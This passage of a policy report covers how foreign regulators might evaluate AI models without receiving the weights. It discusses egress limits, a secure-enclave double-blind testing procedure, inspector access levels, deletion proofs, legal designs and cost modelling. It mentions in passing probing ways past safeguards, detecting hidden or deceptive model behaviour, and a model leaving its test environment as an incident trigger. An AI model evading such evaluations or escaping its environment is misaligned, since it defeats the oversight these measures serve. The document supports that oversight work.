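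The risk of theft depends heavily on how much data can leave those servers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep sensitive models in isolated networks, each in a single facility with a limit on outgoing data. If a model had one trillion weights of one byte each and the limit were 100 kilobytes a second, a thief using the whole connection would need about 116 days to extract the file. An evaluator reading text answers would hardly notice the limit. Measurements of the model's internal activity take up far more space, so evaluators would have to analyse them on site and take away only the results.

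The regulator has something to protect as well, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them well. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer that encrypts whatever it is working on, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one on Google's cloud to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The procedure has six steps:

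1. The developer prepares its model and the evaluator its questions. One of them starts the enclave, which gives that side no special power except to switch it off.
2. Each side obtains a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and checks that it matches the software they agreed to use.
3. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions so that each can write compatible code.
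4. Each side sends its real material and its code to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
5. They review each other's code. Either side can black out secret parts if a tool confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which cannot send data out.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Singapore's government AI safety institute used the same method to test the model on harmful content specific to Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. A foreign government body has thus tested an American company's closed model without receiving a readable copy. The method could also reduce the European Commission's need to turn off a developer's logging, because the enclave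 would hide the Commission's questions while the developer kept watching for intruders.

Both sides must still trust the chip maker and the cloud company not to collude against them, which is harder for rival governments than for business partners. Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies, supplied the chips for the test. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the signed fingerprint, and the evaluators could not inspect all of its code. A European regulator might accept this for a routine test but not if it suspected Google of cheating. A Chinese developer would have little reason to put its weights in such a machine.

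The Google test needed only one graphics chip, but the largest models need many connected chips, and Trask and colleagues describe supporting them as the next step. Human approval also takes longer than the computing. In a 2024 trial with Anthropic and AISI, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues took 28 minutes to approve and run one tiny test, including just over a minute of computing. Both sides were on a call and used harmless stand-ins for their secret material. This procedure would be very slow for an investigator who wanted to change the test after every answer.

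### What inspectors can test

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. A developer can offer each of them without handing over the weights.

| Access | Tests it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Looking for dangerous abilities and ways past safeguards, including on a version trained without refusals | Can miss hidden behaviour, and results depend on how well the evaluator writes prompts |
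| Some internal information and retraining | Measuring how likely the model is to give each answer, and retraining it on chosen data to bring out hidden abilities | Can reveal the model's size and design |
| Full internal access | Looking for signs of deception in the model's calculations, and altering those calculations to see what changes | Carries the greatest risk that someone reconstructs the weights |

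Inspectors also need enough time. Under the EU code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A blocking law that allows inspection should guarantee a minimum period. Otherwise, a developer could comply by offering a visit too short for inspectors to find anything. The home government must also exempt the inspectors from its export controls.

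The hardest thing to verify is that the developer has presented the right model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would confirm which model a test ran on without revealing its details. A secret model is a different problem, because inspectors do not know to ask for it. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit lasting several months could catch careless safety practices and selective reporting of test results, but not a secret training run or sophisticated fraud. Taking a copy of the weights would not help either, since a developer that hides a model will not hand it over.

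### Why nobody can prove that a copy is gone

A regulator might offer to take a copy and delete it after the tests. Destroying the disks in front of witnesses would prove only that those disks were destroyed. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that copying ordinary data is undetectable, so whoever holds a file cannot prove that they kept no secret backup. Even an honest regulator could not be sure that no copy remained, because an intruder might have copied the file before it was deleted.

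Cryptographers have found only limited ways to prove that a file has been deleted. One requires knowing exactly how much a machine can store. The developer makes the machine fill all of its memory with new data and prove that it still holds that data, which leaves no room for the old file. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) calls this a limited notion of deletion, and the method cannot show whether a second machine holds a copy. Another way is to encode the information in quantum states, which nobody can reliably copy. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) develops such a method, but it cannot help with weights that a regulator has already stored on ordinary disks.

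An enclave is more practical because the limits on where the weights can go are in place before anyone sends them. When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the temporary key, and anything left in memory or on disk becomes unreadable. The developer has to trust the chip and the approved software, but not an official's promise to delete the file. The enclave does hold a copy of the weights, so a law that bans copies should exempt one that nobody can read and that exists only during the test.

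### Four complete designs

A drafter could combine these choices in many ways. The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that the developer usually obeys the law.

| Design | Protection against theft | What the foreign regulator can verify | Burden on the company | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on weights and safety data | Strong against theft from a foreign government's systems | Only what it can learn from public use of the model | High, because every refusal may bring a foreign fine | High |
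| Transfer approval with a deadline | Depends on what officials approve | Potentially everything, after a delay | Moderate: applications and waiting | Moderate, and lower if officials usually approve |
| Ban on copies, with in-place inspection | Strong if the developer limits outgoing data | Most of the model's behaviour, but not secret models | Moderate: secure rooms, computing power and staff time | Low |
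| Ban with an exception for incidents and urgent warnings | Strong for weights, weaker for logs | Little before an accident, much more after one | Moderate to high: routine refusals and quick decisions about what counts as an incident | Moderate |

A full ban on disclosure gives the government the most to bargain with, but its security benefit is easy to overestimate because it does not stop thieves from breaking into the developer's systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years. A foreign regulator that cannot examine a model also has good reason to ban the model.

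Requiring official approval for transfers is the most flexible design and the easiest to abuse. Officials can approve an ally's request in a day and refuse an identical one from a rival, or trade approvals for concessions on tariffs. China used this power for years to keep American inspectors away from audit papers. A deadline for decisions prevents endless delay, but officials can still refuse every request.

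Inspection without copying protects the weights and still lets the regulator do most of its work. The regulator should choose what to examine, as in the Chinese audits. The main objection is that the regulator may suspect the developer of showing it a substitute. The minister could then approve placing a copy on a machine that both governments control, though this would be slow to arrange.

An exception for incidents works only if the developer can use it without asking a lawyer first. The law should list clear triggers, such as a model leaving its test environment, the theft of weights, an ongoing attack or a death. Without them, a foreign regulator could call any fault an incident and ask for everything. The developer would warn the foreign authority immediately and tell its own government afterwards. It should face no penalty if an event that looked serious turns out to be minor. The exception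 should cover logs and the analysis of the cause, but not the weights.

The last two designs work best together. Under the combined law, the developer could not hand over copies of weights, but foreign inspectors could test models in place, and the developer could send warnings and incident logs abroad immediately. Officials would need to issue orders only for the few safety records that would help an attacker. A government that distrusts every foreign inspector would reject this combination, but it would then risk other countries refusing to let its models in.

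### What a refusal would cost

Suppose the Commission issues an access decision requiring a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion to provide a copy of a model's weights, but the developer's home law forbids the disclosure. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million.

| Item | Assumption | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for refusing | 60% chance of a €300 million fine, half the maximum | €180 million |
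| Lost sales | 10% chance of losing the EU market for six months, at a cost of €1 billion in profit | €100 million |
| **Total for refusing** | | **€280 million** |
| Cost of the evaluation | Staff, computing power and lawyers | €5 million |
| Theft of the copy | 0.5% chance of a €5 billion loss | €25 million |
| **Total for complying, before any home penalty** | | **€30 million** |

The figure for lost sales is based on a developer assumed to earn €4 billion a year in the EU and keep half of that as profit after running costs. Six months without that market would cost it €2 billion in sales and €1 billion in profit. The cost of the evaluation is also a guess, though Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous auditing could cost several million a year.

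Without a home penalty, complying is €250 million cheaper. The developer will refuse only if the penalty it expects at home is larger than that difference:

home penalty × chance of punishment > €280 million − €30 million

If punishment is certain, the home penalty must exceed €250 million, or 1.25% of turnover, for the developer to refuse the foreign demand. If the developer sees a 25% chance of punishment, the penalty must exceed €1 billion. At 5% it must exceed €5 billion, a quarter of the developer's turnover. Neither France's maximum fine of €90,000 nor China's of 5 million yuan would change the developer's decision even if punishment were certain, although losing its business licence could cost a Chinese developer far more than €250 million.

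The answer depends heavily on the assumptions about the Commission and the design of the law. In the table, "inspection offer" means the developer refuses to hand over a copy of the model but lets the Commission test it in place, as the developer's home law allows. The assumptions for that case are a 10% chance of the €300 million fine, a 1% chance of losing the market, the same evaluation cost and one-tenth of the risk of theft.

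| Case | Expected cost of refusing a copy | Home penalty at which the choice flips, with a 25% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | €280 million | €1 billion |
| Lenient Commission: 60% chance of a €50 million fine and no loss of the market | €30 million | Any penalty |
| Severe Commission: certain fine of €600 million and a 50% chance of losing the market | €1.1 billion | €4.28 billion |
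| Inspection offer | €47.5 million | €70 million |

If the Commission is lenient, even a trivial home penalty could determine what the developer does. The home government has a strong reason to allow inspection. In this example, a ban that lets the developer offer inspection needs a penalty only about one-fourteenth as large as a ban without that option to stop the developer from handing over a copy. It also leaves the developer with expected costs of €47.5 million instead of €280 million.

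The calculation assumes the developer cares only about average costs in one dispute. Managers who might go to prison would give much more weight to a small chance of prosecution. A developer that expects many similar requests may also refuse the first one to discourage the rest, or comply to keep a good relationship with the regulator.

### A joint request procedure

The two governments could remove most of this conflict by agreeing in advance on how to handle requests. The regulator would send each request to the developer and its home authority at the same time. The home authority would have ten working days, or 24 hours if the request followed an incident, to approve the request, narrow it or propose in-place inspection. Neither government would punish the developer while it waited for a decision, and the developer would preserve everything the request covered.

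Some of the legal basis exists already. Article 4 of China's Decree 835 allows consultations between the competent authorities when China and another state both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct. The European Commission's implementing regulation lets it invite a developer to propose other methods for sharing information in real time, and gives the developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can impose a fine. Governments could also agree on standard technical procedures. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined, whose software was used in the enclave tests, on evaluations that protect developers' data and could lead to voluntary standards.

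In the example, suppose the governments agree on in-place inspection and the chance of the €300 million fine falls to 2%. It doesn't fall to zero because the developer could still be punished for obstructing the inspection. The expected fine would be €6 million, and adding €5 million for the evaluation and €2.5 million for the reduced risk of theft would bring the total to €13.5 million. That is less than half the cost of handing over a copy, even if the home country imposed no penalty for doing so.

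The procedure would work only if the foreign regulator had to use it first, unlike the treaty route that Canadian police were free to ignore in the OVH case. The home government would also have to accept limits. If it missed the deadline for responding to a request for safety data, the developer should be free to answer, and if it refused a request, it should offer the regulator another way to check the same facts.

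The regulator would give up the advantage of surprise, because the home government might warn the developer before the developer had to preserve its records. This matters little for a routine evaluation but could ruin an investigation into concealment. The agreement could let the regulator order the developer to preserve specific records immediately, and the regulator would notify the home government a day later. Until the home government answered, the developer would not have to send anything abroad, but it could not lawfully delete those records.
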